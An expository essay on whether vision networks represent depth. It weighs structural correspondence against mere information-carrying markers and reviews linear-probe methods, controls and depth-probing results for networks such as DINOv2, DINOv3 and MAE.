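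Structural correspondences are even easier to find in a neural network, because every weighted sum of an activation's entries is a magnitude. A linear probe for tokens of 768 numbers has 769 adjustable values. Unless the tokens depend on one another in special ways, such a probe can match the 256 tokens of one photograph to any 256 numbers, including random ones. A perfect fit to that photograph would therefore be no evidence that the tokens represent depth. Testing the probe on new photographs, as Sanghavi did, rules out such an accident, but not a correspondence with something that is only correlated with depth, such as height in the image.

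Equivariance has the same weakness. If f gives every input a different output, a suitable g' always exists. It finds the input that produced the output, applies g to that input, and runs f again. The equation is informative only if g' is much simpler than this, for example a rotation.

### Resemblance runs in both directions

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made another objection famous in 1968. If a portrait resembles a duke, the duke resembles the portrait to the same degree, but he doesn't represent it. A homomorphism can run in only one direction, as when many temperatures correspond to the same height of a thermometer's column. But this doesn't answer the objection in general, because two copies of the same map correspond perfectly in both directions and neither has to represent the other.

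The usual reply is that resemblance explains less. Facchin distinguishes why something is a representation at all from what it represents, and he allows that structural similarity may settle neither. It may settle only how the target is represented. For example, if a sheet of paper is a map of France, its layout determines where it places Lyon, but social practice makes it a map of France. People use maps to find their way around countries, not the reverse, so the asymmetry comes from use. No person reads a representation inside a network, so the rest of the network has to take the place of the user.

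### Exploited correspondence

Structural correspondences are too easy to find, so Nicholas Shea argues that a system must exploit a correspondence before it can count as representing anything by it. This requirement also supplies the asymmetry that correspondence alone lacks. Williams divides the requirement into two questions.

One question is whether later processing is sensitive to the relation between internal states. That relation has to make a difference beyond the effects each state has on its own. Neurons probably differ slightly in colour, and with enough ingenuity someone could match their shades to the distances of nearby objects. But nothing in the brain responds to the colour difference between two neurons, so the match has no effect on anything.

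The other question is whether the system succeeds because the internal relation matches this particular structure in the world. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. The brain might well respond to those internal distances, but the asteroids would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

Place cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, are the standard example of a correspondence that may pass both tests. Each cell fires mainly when a rat is in a certain place, and cells for adjacent places tend to excite each other. In several models of route planning, activity spreads through these connections while the rat is not moving, which identifies the shortest route to a goal. If these models are right, the rat has a map made up of these connections, regardless of where the cells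 lie in the tissue, so it would not look like a map to someone examining the brain.

A system's history determines what counts as success for it. Frogs snap at small black things that fly past, but the habit persisted because many of those things were food, so a frog that catches a pellet has failed. Williams applies this to language models. Suppose Poland quietly moved its capital to Kraków while most people went on writing "Warsaw". A model trained only to predict the next word would still be right to produce "Warsaw", but one trained further to answer truthfully would be wrong.

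### Maps in the brain

Supporters of structural representation say neuroscientists have already found it. *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* maintains that neuroscientists can observe, measure and manipulate neural representations in the laboratory, and that these representations are structural. The early visual cortex looks like an obvious case because its layout is retinotopic.

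Facchin denies that anyone has observed such a representation in the brain. He argues that if a surgeon could move neurons around without altering their connections or responses, behaviour would stay the same, so the neurons' map-like layout does not guide behaviour. He also cites an experiment by Hartmann and colleagues, who connected infrared sensors to the part of rats' brains that handles touch. The connections matched the body map in this area in some rats and violated it in others. All the rats eventually learned to tell infrared lights apart about equally well, although those with matching connections learned faster. This evidence is imperfect, because the experiment also changed which sensors fed which neurons, as Facchin admits, and because faster learning is some benefit. But his main argument is persuasive, and it resembles the argument about shuffled tokens.

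He has a separate argument against the hippocampal map. Place cells also respond to odours, touch and the timing of events, so they don't correspond one-to-one with places. Maley's looser definition doesn't remove the problem. A thermometer column merges temperatures that are nearly the same, which only lowers its resolution, but a cell that responds to both a corner of the maze and a smell merges unrelated things. One could instead look for the correspondence in combinations of many cells, as a linear probe does with the entries of a token. That may well be the right level, but there are again so many possible combinations that correspondences are easy to find.

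Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, reply to Facchin that brains exploit several correspondences at once and can check them against each other. They contrast this with a typewriter, which responds to every keystroke regardless of what the words mean. A mechanism that detects a conflict between two sources of information is at least responding to something that bears on truth. However, their definition of correspondence formally requires the structure to carry over for only some of the items. Almost anything would meet that requirement, so their account depends on measuring how good the match is and what difference it makes.

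In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) finds no good general reason to believe that the units and layers of these models mirror in detail what they model. He compares them to a physics model that reproduces the large-scale flow of a fluid by moving particles around a grid. Anyone who took its individual points for bits of real fluid would draw false conclusions. Accurate outputs are therefore weak evidence that a network's internal structure matches what it models, but this doesn't rule out a particular correspondence that someone has found and tested.

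### Testing for exploitation

Williams looks for such tests in research on language models. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that some models answer questions about capitals by adding a vector to an activation at certain layers, which turns the answer from "Poland" into "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while a model processed a question about China tended to shift its answer towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and it often made the right city more likely without changing the answer. Williams takes this as a hint, not proof, that processing is sensitive to relations between activations.

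Chen and colleagues came closer to testing whether such a correspondence contributes to a model's success. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of two language models, then pushed the activations towards or away from the values for the correct location. Pushing them away clearly damaged the models' ability to name a city's country, while pushing them closer improved it only slightly.

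Williams sees two remaining problems. First, the models had learned only to predict words, so the researchers should have measured success by how probable the answers were as text, not by whether they were true. Second, the experiment did not test a rival explanation. Words for nearby places tend to occur together, so the activations might match the statistics of language and match geography only as a side effect. Williams proposes changing the two matches separately to see which matters more for performance. This is possible where the statistics and the geography differ. For example, texts may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra.

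The same design would work for depth in a vision network, where the obvious rival explanation is that the activations match height in the image. The two can be distinguished on ceilings, where surfaces higher in the image are nearer. A researcher could alter the activations to match true depth better without changing their match with image height, then do the reverse, and compare the effects on the task that the network learned. Training a classifier to name objects doesn't directly reward correct depth, but depth could still be a useful intermediate step, just as a language model might use real geography to predict the next word. If only the match with image height affected performance, the network would not be exploiting a correspondence with depth, even if a probe produced a good depth map.

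## Markers that carry depth without resembling it

A network could make good use of depth without any such correspondence. A clerk with access to the register can identify a car's owner from its number plate, even though similar plates don't belong to similar people. An internal state related to depth in the same way is still a marker of depth, even if similar states don't correspond to similar depths.

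What makes a state a marker is that it carries information, and this has an exact meaning in statistics. A state carries information about a property if the two are statistically dependent, so that learning the state changes the probabilities of the property's possible values. Suppose a surface is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4 metres away, and one entry of an activation is 1 for the nearest distance and 0 for the other two. Before we look at the entry, each distance has a probability of one third. If the entry is 1, the distance is certainly 1 metre, and if it is 0, the other two distances have a probability of one half each. The amount of information, in bits, is

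I(X; R) = Σ p(x, r) log₂ [p(x, r) / (p(x) p(r))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of a distance x and a state r. It is zero when the two are independent. Here it is about 0.92 bits, out of the log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits needed to settle the distance completely.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of dependence as the least restrictive concept of representation used in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. The concept requires only that the dependence not be spurious. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are, and every layer of a network represents the network's input.

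### Why a marker might be enough

Consider a robot that has to brake when a surface is less than 1.5 metres away. The part of its network that controls the brakes receives numbers from earlier layers. If those numbers distinguish 1 metre from 2 and 4 metres, the robot can brake at the right moment, and it doesn't matter whether the number for 4 metres is larger than the number for 2. The general argument runs as follows:

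1. Earlier layers affect what a network does only through the numbers they pass on.
2. If a later layer can reliably recover depth from those numbers, it can do anything that depends on depth.
3. Two codes that allow equally reliable recovery therefore support the same behaviour.
4. A resemblance between the code and depth adds nothing.

Markers can carry a quantity without resembling it, as binary numbers do in computers. In four binary digits, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so these neighbours differ in every digit, while 8 and 0 differ in only one. Computers still do arithmetic correctly because their circuits are designed for this code.

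But the argument assumes that depth can be recovered reliably. A network has to learn to recover it from examples, and some codes make this learning easier than others.

### Two codes for three surfaces

Take the three surfaces at 1, 2 and 4 metres again. Code A gives them the activations 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Code B uses three numbers for each surface: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A linear probe reads both codes without error:

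- code A: depth = 10a
- code B: depth = 1b₁ + 2b₂ + 4b₃

For the farthest surface, the first formula gives 10 × 0.4 = 4 and the second gives 0 + 0 + 4 = 4. Both codes carry the full 1.58 bits. They differ in how far apart they place the surfaces:

| Pair of surfaces | Difference in depth | Distance in code A | Distance in code B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m and 2 m | 1 m | 0.1 | √2 |
| 2 m and 4 m | 2 m | 0.2 | √2 |
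| 1 m and 4 m | 3 m | 0.3 | √2 |

In code A, distances between activations are proportional to differences in depth. In code B, any two surfaces differ by 1 in exactly two entries, so the distance between their activations is always √(1² + 1²) = √2. These distances don't reflect the fact that 2 metres is closer to 1 metre than to 4. A perfect linear probe therefore doesn't guarantee a structural correspondence between activations and depth.

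The probe's weighted sum rises with depth for code B only because of the weights someone chose, so the rise doesn't show that code B contains an ordered magnitude. The weights 4, 1 and 2 would make the sum fall and then rise, and a suitable choice of weights could produce any three numbers. The numbering of code B's entries doesn't supply an order either, since we could swap the first and third entries, along with their weights, without changing any result. Code A leaves much less freedom. If a probe with one weight and one constant gives 1 metre for 0.1 and 2 metres for 0.2, it must give 4 metres for 0.4, which is correct.

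Code B even makes it easier for a later unit to respond only to the surface at 2 metres. The unit can respond whenever b₂ is greater than 0.5. In code A, no threshold on a weighted sum can single out that surface, because the sum can only rise or fall steadily with a, and its value, 0.2, lies between the other two.

Code A works better for depths that were missing from the training examples. If it continues in the same way, a surface at 3 metres gets the activation 0.3, and the probe reads it correctly. In code B, the new surface might turn on a fourth entry, for which the probe has learned no weight. Code A also makes it easier for a layer to compare surfaces, because a difference of 0.3 means three metres between any two of them. Resemblance therefore helps with generalising to new depths and comparisons.

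A researcher could test this by fitting a probe without any surfaces between 2.5 and 3.5 metres, then trying it on those surfaces. New photographs alone are a weaker test, because they mostly contain the same range of depths as the old ones. The kind of readout also matters. The depth readout for DINOv2 that sorts patches into 256 intervals has separate weights for each one, so it could succeed even if the intervals were as unrelated as the entries of code B.

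A real network may fall between these extremes. Suppose that neighbouring entries overlap, so that the three surfaces get the codes (1, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 1). The code for the nearest surface is about 0.87 from the code for the middle one and 1.41 from the code for the farthest. These distances preserve the order of the depths but not their spacing, since the middle code is equally far from the other two.

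In *The physics of representation*, the neuroscientist Poldrack (2020) argues much more generally that anything that behaves intelligently must have internal states that reflect the structure of the world. His example is a grey photograph of his cat, with about 1.5 million pixels and 256 possible shades for each. The number of possible pictures of this size far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe, so no system could store the right response to each one. Yet networks recognise objects with only tens of millions of parameters.

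That is a good argument against a giant table of pictures and answers, but it doesn't show which of the two codes the network uses. A network could use regularities in images to select which entry of code B to turn on. The structure would then be in the processing that leads to the code, and the code for depth could still be arbitrary.

### Whether the difference is one of degree

Philosophers use the terms "indicator", "detector" and "receptor" for a state that signals a condition simply by occurring. A smoke alarm is an example, and so is each entry of code B. Nirshberg and Shapiro argue that indicators are just very coarse structural representations, a position Artiga discusses in *Understanding Structural Representations*.

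They imagine a set of spring scales. The first spring stretches by one centimetre for each full gram, so it represents weight structurally, as Maley's stepped thermometer represents temperature. The next spring moves only at every second gram, another at every fourth, and so on, up to a spring that makes a single jump at 100 kilograms. That last spring is in effect a switch that indicates a heavy load. Each spring is only a little less precise than the one before, so structural representation doesn't seem to give way to mere indication at any particular point in the series. Morgan had similarly compared a car's fuel gauge with its oil light, which has fewer states but is still a measuring instrument.

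Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, who defend the distinction, imagine a thermostat whose metal strip responds to temperature in a scrambled way, so that its shape at 33 °C is closer to its shape at 17 °C than to its shape at 34 °C. The thermostat still works as before, as long as each shape switches the furnace correctly for the temperature. It therefore never depended on the relations between the shapes. A map, by contrast, becomes useless if someone scrambles the relations between its points.

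Nirshberg and Shapiro answer that the scrambled shapes still resemble temperatures once we consider how the thermostat reads them. They compare this to Kosslyn's functional space, in which a row of cells can hold a square if the right process reads it. But if any successful way of reading a code counts as a resemblance, then code B resembles depth as soon as something applies the weights 1, 2 and 4, and resemblance no longer distinguishes one readable code from another.

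Artiga thinks the two sides mean different things by "using a structural correspondence". Some crickets have hearing cells that respond to the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose such a cell is either on or off. It fires faster when it is on, just as a bat's call is higher in frequency than ordinary noise, so there is a correspondence of sorts. The cricket benefits from this correspondence in that each state occurs at the right time, but it doesn't use the relation between on and off to learn about the relation between the two sounds. A traveller planning a route does use the relations between points on a map. Detectors are therefore structural representations if use means only that each state occurs when it should, but generally not if it means that the system relies on relations between states.

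This reply seems right, and the two depth codes show a case that the springs leave out. Every spring in the series keeps the weights in order, and only the precision changes. Code B is as precise as code A for the three surfaces, but it does not keep them in order. With only two surfaces, this difference would disappear, because each code would contain a single distance, with nothing to compare it to. A switch is a convenient end point for the argument for the same reason, since it has only two states.

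Nirshberg and Shapiro accept something close to this when they discuss vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. The calls could be ranked by how high up the predators usually are, but the monkeys do not use such a ranking. Nirshberg and Shapiro therefore agree that the set of calls is not a structural representation, although they maintain that each single call is. For depth, the set matters, because the question is whether the network relies on relations among its states for near, middling and far surfaces.

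The distinction may still not settle which states should be called representations. Facchin argues that some receptors satisfy even the most demanding account of what structural representations do, and Artiga doubts that a stricter definition would pick out a robust scientific kind. There could be a real difference between code A and code B even if both are right.

### Decoding from the retina

If a marker only has to carry information, the retina carries a marker for cats, although hardly anyone thinks that it recognises them. Everything a person sees passes through the retina, so a powerful enough decoder could detect from retinal signals that there is a cat on the sofa.

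Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, explain why this problem carries over to artificial networks. If each stage of processing depends only on the stage before, later stages can lose information about the scene but never gain any:

I(depth; layer 8) ≤ I(depth; layer 1) ≤ I(depth; photograph).

This result, the data processing inequality, makes the photograph itself at least as good a marker of depth as any layer of the network.

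The natural response is to limit the decoder's power, which is why researchers use linear probes. But whether information is usable always depends on who or what is decoding it. Baker and colleagues compare the retina to an encrypted file, which is useful only to someone who has the key. Most people's brains can identify objects from retinal signals, so the retina may contain that information in a form its owner can use, even if an outsider with a simpler decoder can't.

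A linear probe approximates a reader of limited ability, but single neurons can do more than add up their inputs. In a vision transformer, self-attention first rescales each token and takes weighted sums of its entries, a step that a linear probe models fairly well. The small network that follows can also compute things that no weighted sum can. The next layer may therefore be able to use a property that a linear probe misses.

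Comparing layers is informative when the decoder is limited. Patel and colleagues, cited by Baker and colleagues, found that a linear decoder could read an object's pose from the middle layers of a convolutional network trained only to name categories, but not from the input or output layers. The pixels already contained the information, so the early layers must have changed its format. But an object's pose does not affect its category, and the result does not show whether the network needed pose information or whether it was a by-product of other processing.

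Probes can easily decode by-products. Ivanova and colleagues mention an experiment in which probes decoded a property that researchers had inserted at random into half of the inputs. They also point out that an ordinary probe measures only the property it is trained to decode, and nothing else in the activation. For example, one number in a 768-number token could give the depth exactly while the other 767 respond to colour and texture. A probe would then decode depth perfectly, even though depth would explain very little of the token's activation. To detect this, a researcher has to predict the activations from the depths instead, using what neuroscientists call an encoding model.

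### Error and determinate content

A representation can be wrong, and statistical dependence alone doesn't explain how. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who at first reaches left for an object on the right. It is natural to say this person's visual system misrepresents where things are. But its internal states depend on the positions of objects just as strongly as before, so they carry the same amount of information.

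Code B allows an exact version of this example. Suppose something swaps its first and third entries, so that the surface at 1 metre now produces (0, 0, 1). The old probe reads this as 4 metres. A newly fitted probe with the weights 4, 2 and 1 makes no mistakes, so a researcher who fits a new probe after every change would never notice a problem. But a robot whose brakes still follow the old code will drive into the wall, so there is an error only relative to a particular reader.

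Statistical dependence also doesn't show which of several properties a marker represents. Certain cells in the early visual cortex respond to an edge between a light and a dark patch. Such a cell carries information about edges in the image, boundaries between objects and details of texture, and statistics alone give no reason to prefer one of these. Depth has the same problem. If a camera with a focal length of 200 pixels looks straight ahead from 1.5 metres above a level floor, a point on the floor at depth Z appears 300/Z pixels below the horizon, which is 150 pixels at 2 metres and 75 pixels at 4 metres. In photographs of only bare floor, any marker of depth is therefore an equally good marker of height in the image.

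DINOv2's readout gives believable depth for a painting of a street, although the canvas is flat. The underlying state is wrong if it represents the distance to the visible surface, but right if it represents the distances the scene appears to have. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because whenever a state seems mistaken, one can redescribe its content to include the case it seemed to get wrong.

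Poldrack thinks the training objective can determine when an artificial network's representation is wrong. An invisible change to a photograph of a panda can make a network classify it as a gibbon. The network was trained to minimise mistakes about which animal is in the picture, and by that standard the answer is wrong. Without that standard, one could say that the network's "gibbon" state means "gibbon, or panda altered in this way", which would make the answer correct.

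This is convincing for a classifier's final answer. It helps less with depth in DINOv2 or in the middle layers of a network trained to name objects, because neither training objective specifies the correct distance for a painted street. Deriving the content from what the depth state contributes to the trained task would require knowing how the network uses that state.

Poldrack doesn't think dependence is enough for representation. Beta cells in the pancreas respond to blood sugar with electrical signals much like those of neurons, but few philosophers would say they represent it as the brain represents the contents of thought. Besides structure, he emphasises that brain states can play their role without their usual cause. When researchers directly stimulated cells in a mouse's visual cortex, the mouse behaved as though it saw something that wasn't there.

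### Information, usability and use

People often disagree about markers because they have different ideas of what representation involves. Baker and colleagues distinguish four features: a state carries information, the information is useful for a task, its format is usable, and the system uses it. A state can easily have some of these features without the others. A rat looking for food in a maze may have detailed, easily decoded information about the texture of the walls that doesn't help it find the food. The same information becomes useful if the rat wants to climb out.

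They use these features to distinguish three levels of thinking about representation. At the level of information, any state that depends on depth represents it. At the level of usability, the state must also suit a possible task or have a format that a plausible reader could handle. At the level of use, it must affect later processing or behaviour. For instance, someone watching a cloud of moving dots may have many internal states that carry information about the direction of motion, but only those that contribute to their judgement of the overall direction count as representations at the level of use.

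A linear probe is a standard way to test whether a network holds information in a format that a simple decoder could use. It doesn't test whether the network actually uses that information. If the probe fails, the information may be absent or it may be there in another format.

The authors don't rank the levels and consider work at each worthwhile. An engineer building a depth estimator on top of a frozen network, for example, needs only usable information and can ignore how the original network used it. Problems start when researchers use evidence for one level to support a claim at another. At a conference in 2024, the authors asked visitors to their poster to mark the level at which they thought about representation and the level at which they published. Some thought in terms of use but published on usability, and nobody reported publishing at a higher level than the one at which they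 thought. The poll was small and informal, but it is consistent with how a sentence like "the network represents depth" can suggest more than a probe has tested.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the field more simply, into theories that base what a state represents on the information it carries, and so on its causes, and theories that base it on how the state is used, and so on its effects. He considers it a general problem for probing that it relies on information rather than use, although interventions sometimes help to validate its results. He also notes that informational theories work better for perception than for abstract concepts such as democracy. Depth is therefore a favourable case for these theories, but the floor and the painted street show that it is still difficult.

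One of his examples combines both kinds of evidence. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to read the state of the board from its activations. When researchers changed an activation so that the probe read a white piece on a square instead of a black one, the network's moves became better suited to a board with a white piece there. The state the probe had found therefore affected play as one would expect from its supposed content.

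Some effects are less specific. Neuroscientists have known for decades that a brain region called the optic tectum controls how frogs catch prey, but this did not reveal the format of the region's states or settle whether they represent food or just small moving things. Similarly, if changing an activation makes a robot brake later, the activation might encode the distance to an obstacle or merely how large the obstacle looks.

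## What linear probes for depth have found

Most research on depth inside vision networks relies on probes. The meaning of a probe's score, such as an error of 0.31 metres, depends on how researchers trained the probe and what they compared it with.

### Training and scoring a depth probe

The usual test is NYU Depth V2, a collection of indoor scenes that Silberman and colleagues published in 2012, with a measured depth for most pixels. *Growing to See* (2026), which presents a more efficient way to train vision transformers, describes a typical procedure. The researchers fit the probe on 24,230 frames and test it on 653 others. At each position, the probe computes 256 weighted sums, using the same weights everywhere and nothing from neighbouring positions. Each sum belongs to one of 256 distances spaced evenly between 0.001 and 10 metres, about four centimetres apart. The probe sets negative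 sums to zero, adds 0.1 to each and divides by the total, which gives 256 shares pₖ that add up to 1. The estimate is the average of the distances cₖ, weighted by these shares:

depth = Σₖ pₖcₖ

With only three distances of 1, 2 and 3 metres, sums of 3, 1 and −2 would become 3.1, 1.1 and 0.1, giving shares of 0.72, 0.26 and 0.02 and an estimate of about 1.3 metres. The last steps are not linear, so "linear probe" is a slightly loose name for this. The researcher also fixes the range of possible answers in advance. If a token gave the probe no information and all 256 sums were zero, the estimate would be 5 metres, the middle of the range.

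Two scores are common. The root mean squared error, or RMSE, is

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σᵢ (d̂ᵢ − dᵢ)²],

where dᵢ is the measured depth at pixel i, d̂ᵢ is the estimate and n is the number of measured pixels. The other score, δ₁, is the share of pixels for which the larger of the two depths is less than 1.25 times the smaller.

If surfaces at 1, 2, 4 and 8 metres get estimates of 1.3, 2.1, 4.2 and 7 metres, the RMSE is about 0.53 metres, almost entirely because of the farthest surface. That surface still passes the ratio test, since 8/7 is about 1.14. The nearest surface fails it, although its estimate is only 30 centimetres off, so δ₁ is 75 per cent. A wrong scale worsens both scores unless the researcher corrects for it first. A depth map with perfect proportions but every distance a third too large would have a δ₁ of zero.

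Small differences between papers may come from how the scores are calculated. *Growing to See* computes the RMSE for each image and then averages over images. For two images with equally many pixels and errors of 0.2 and 0.6 metres, this gives 0.40 metres, while pooling the pixels gives 0.45. The procedure also averages the estimates for each photograph and its mirror image, which can improve the score without any change to the network.

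### Controls

Rooms resemble one another, so even a poor method gets some of their depth right. Researchers need other scores for comparison to find out how much a trained network adds.

- **Raw input.** A colour patch 16 pixels wide contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, exactly as many as a token in the network that Sanghavi studied. A probe on the pixels of such a patch would therefore have as many weights as a probe on the token. The token also contains a position code, so a fair comparison would give the pixel probe each patch's row and column as well.
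- **An untrained network.** A transformer with random weights already keeps one token per patch and mixes information between tokens. Its score shows what the design contributes before any learning.
- **Shuffled labels.** If a researcher reassigns the measured depths at random among all patches, the probe should do no better than a constant guess. Swapping whole depth maps between photographs is a milder control, because it preserves the typical layout of a room, with the near floor at the bottom. A probe could still learn this layout from the position codes, and its score would show how much position alone achieves.
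- **Control tasks.** John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed these for language models in 2019. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising. As Ivanova and colleagues report, an overly expressive probe can do this. Hewitt and Liang therefore look at how much better a probe does on the real task than on the control task. For depth, one could assign an arbitrary distance to each kind of object, say three metres to all chairs and one metre to all lamps. A probe that learned these distances well would show that it can turn object recognition into any numbers the researcher likes.

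The last control matters because objects have typical places. If wardrobes usually stand against the far wall, a probe that detects "wardrobe" in a token can estimate the wardrobe's depth even if the network has not computed any distances.

Researchers also limit the probe's capacity, usually by making it linear, but a linear probe can still be large. A probe that computes 256 weighted sums from tokens of 1,024 numbers, the usual length in a large vision transformer, has 262,144 weights, compared with 768 for Sanghavi's single sum. Ivanova and colleagues mention that, instead of fixing a limit, researchers can measure how complex the mapping from activations to the property has to be. This shows how easily the property can be decoded, rather than only whether it can be.

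A low score can also result from how researchers define the property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a claim of linear encoding is well defined only for a particular network, layer, dataset and definition of the property. Its example is again a network trained on Othello. Linear probes that sorted pieces into black and white were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, but they reached 99 per cent when Neel Nanda and colleagues sorted the pieces by whether they belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

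Something similar could happen with depth. On a level floor, a point's distance below the horizon in the image is proportional to 1/Z, so a network might encode 1/Z instead of the depth Z. For surfaces at 1, 2 and 4 metres, 1/Z is 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The formula 3 − 2/Z gives the right depth for the first two but 2.5 metres for the third, and no linear function of 1/Z fits all three. A readout with 256 distances can partly compensate, because its averaging step lets its output vary nonlinearly with 1/Z.

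### An early survey by property

Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, asked yes-or-no questions about pairs of regions in a photograph. They took the outlines of the regions from existing annotations and averaged the network's activations within each outline. A linear classifier received the difference between the two averages, or its absolute value when the order of the regions didn't matter. For each property, they trained classifiers on 400 photographs, used 100 more to choose the best layer, and tested the chosen classifier on up to 1,000 others.

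Each score below is the percentage chance that the classifier ranks a random "yes" pair above a random "no" pair, so guessing would score 50. Stable Diffusion and VQGAN are both image generators, and VQGAN is older.

| Question about regions A and B | DINOv2 | Stable Diffusion | VQGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are they on the same plane? | 94.5 | 96.3 | 81.3 |
| Are they on perpendicular planes? | 82.1 | 86.0 | 62.0 |
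| Are they made of the same material? | 83.5 | 83.6 | 65.5 |
| Does B support A? | 92.8 | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| Is one the shadow of the other? | 95.8 | 95.4 | 89.0 |
| Are they parts of one partly hidden object? | 84.4 | 84.8 | 78.4 |
| Is A farther away than B? | 99.7 | 99.6 | 91.8 |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion do well on scene geometry, support, shadow and depth, and less well on material and occlusion. Perpendicular planes are an exception, since DINOv2 scores lower on them than on material or occlusion. The questions use different datasets, so comparisons between their scores are uncertain. The occlusion question tests grouping, for example whether two visible pieces of a sofa belong to the same sofa, rather than which object is in front. A model could therefore score poorly on it and still do very well on depth.

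The depth question was fairly easy. The researchers kept a pair of regions only if one was, on average, at least 1.2 times as far away as the other, because people also struggle to judge smaller differences. VQGAN, the weakest of the five networks they tested, still reached 91.8. Regions lower in a photograph of a room are usually nearer, which may explain part of that score, but the only baseline was guessing, so we can't tell how much. Position doesn't as easily explain the difference between 91.8 and 99.7, since it is presumably available in both networks.

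The design has an advantage over measuring errors in metres. For depth, the classifier computes

w·(vA − vB) = w·vA − w·vB,

where vA and vB are the averaged activations. So it gives each region a single number and judges the region with the larger number to be farther away. Both regions come from the same photograph, so the classifier can't succeed just by telling large rooms from small ones. In DINOv2, one weighted sum puts the surfaces within a photograph in almost the right order. That is the kind of pattern a structural map requires, although, as with the code that gave each of three surfaces its own entry, suitable weights can produce an order that the activations themselves lack.

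### Scores for newer networks

*DINOv3* reports an RMSE of 0.309 metres on NYU Depth V2 for its largest network, which has seven billion weights, compared with 0.372 for DINOv2. On KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes with much greater distances, the error is 2.346 metres for DINOv3 and 2.624 for DINOv2. In July 2026, *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* reported a slightly lower indoor error for LingBot-Vision, a network with about a billion weights. The table gives the errors in metres from that comparison, which used only linear readouts.

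| Network | Learned from | NYU Depth V2 | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-Vision | images, with edges as an extra target | 0.296 | 2.552 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (largest) | mainly video | 0.307 | 2.461 |
| DINOv3 (largest) | images | 0.309 | 2.346 |
| DINOv2 | images | 0.372 | 2.624 |
| SigLIP 2 | images and captions | 0.494 | 3.273 |
| PEcore | images and captions | 0.590 | 4.119 |
| V-JEPA 2 | mainly video | 0.642 | 4.650 |

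The developers of the new networks ran these comparisons themselves, and the differences among the top three are too small to mean much. The gap between the best and worst networks is more informative. The worst indoor error is more than twice the best, with the same kind of readout and the same measured depths. The probe and the regular layout of rooms can't explain this difference, so the networks must differ in how much depth information a linear readout can get from them. But the table doesn't include an untrained network or an estimate from position alone, so it doesn't show how much of any single score is due to what the network learned.

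Accuracy at recognising objects doesn't explain the ranking well either. *DINOv3* reports that PEcore averages 94.5 per cent on object classification across twelve small datasets, against 93.0 for DINOv3, yet PEcore's depth error is almost twice as large. This is only suggestive, because classification uses a summary of the whole image, whereas the depth probe uses the last layer's patch tokens. PEcore may have better patch tokens in earlier layers.

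A smaller LingBot-Vision experiment isolates the effect of the training task by comparing several networks of the same size trained on the same images. A network trained with a method similar to DINOv2's had an error of 0.474 metres. Training it to also predict where edges run through hidden patches reduced the error to 0.446, and further changes reduced it to 0.440. Hiding the patches that contained edges, without training the network to predict the edges, gave an error of 0.481.

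*Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* explains the gain by noting that a good depth readout needs features that stay smooth within a surface and change sharply where one object hides another. If so, part of the improvement comes from locating the edges of surfaces more precisely, not from judging their distance better. This would also explain why LingBot-Vision's lead over DINOv2 shrinks from 20 per cent indoors to 3 per cent on KITTI, where road and sky fill much of the image. Position in the image also predicts depth unusually well on a level road, so any network has less to add.

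LingBot-Vision's developers also used NYU Depth V2 images to search the web for similar training photographs. The network was therefore trained on many photographs of rooms like those in the test, though without depth measurements.

### Three decoders for the same tokens

A poor linear score can mean that depth information is missing or just that it is hard to read. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by applying three decoders to the same frozen networks. The first is linear and the second is a small nonlinear network (an MLP). Both process each position separately, while the third, DPT, combines information from across the image.

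The table compares large versions of DINOv2, MAE and iBOT by their δ₁ on NYU Depth V2, without any correction for scale. MAE (masked autoencoder) learns to fill in the missing pixels of photographs that have many patches hidden. iBOT learns both to predict hidden patches and to produce matching outputs for different views of an image. All three decoders had access to several layers at once.

| Network | Linear | MLP | DPT |
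|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | 0.916 | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| iBOT-L | 0.820 | 0.838 | 0.852 |
| MAE-L | 0.603 | 0.639 | 0.702 |

In DINOv2, a linear readout recovers most of the depth information that the strongest decoder, DPT, can recover. In MAE, DPT improves on the linear readout by almost ten percentage points. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain from linear to MLP to information encoded nonlinearly within single tokens, and the gain from MLP to DPT to information spread over several patches. On this reading, depth is easy to read from individual tokens in DINOv2 but is spread across patches in MAE.

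The raw differences exaggerate the contrast, because DINOv2 has less room to improve. Its linear readout fails on 8.4 per cent of pixels, and DPT cuts this to 5.2 per cent, removing 39 per cent of the failures. DPT removes only 25 per cent of MAE's failures. So MAE depends more on context if the gain is measured in percentage points, but not if it is measured as the share of errors corrected. The ranking of the networks is the same on either measure, because DINOv2 with the weakest decoder is far ahead of MAE with the strongest.

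A larger decoder than DPT might find more information in MAE, so the DPT score is not the upper limit that the paper suggests it is. MAE has to preserve much of the image to fill in missing pixels, and the image is enough to estimate depth, so MAE's tokens probably contain much more depth information than any of these decoders recovered.

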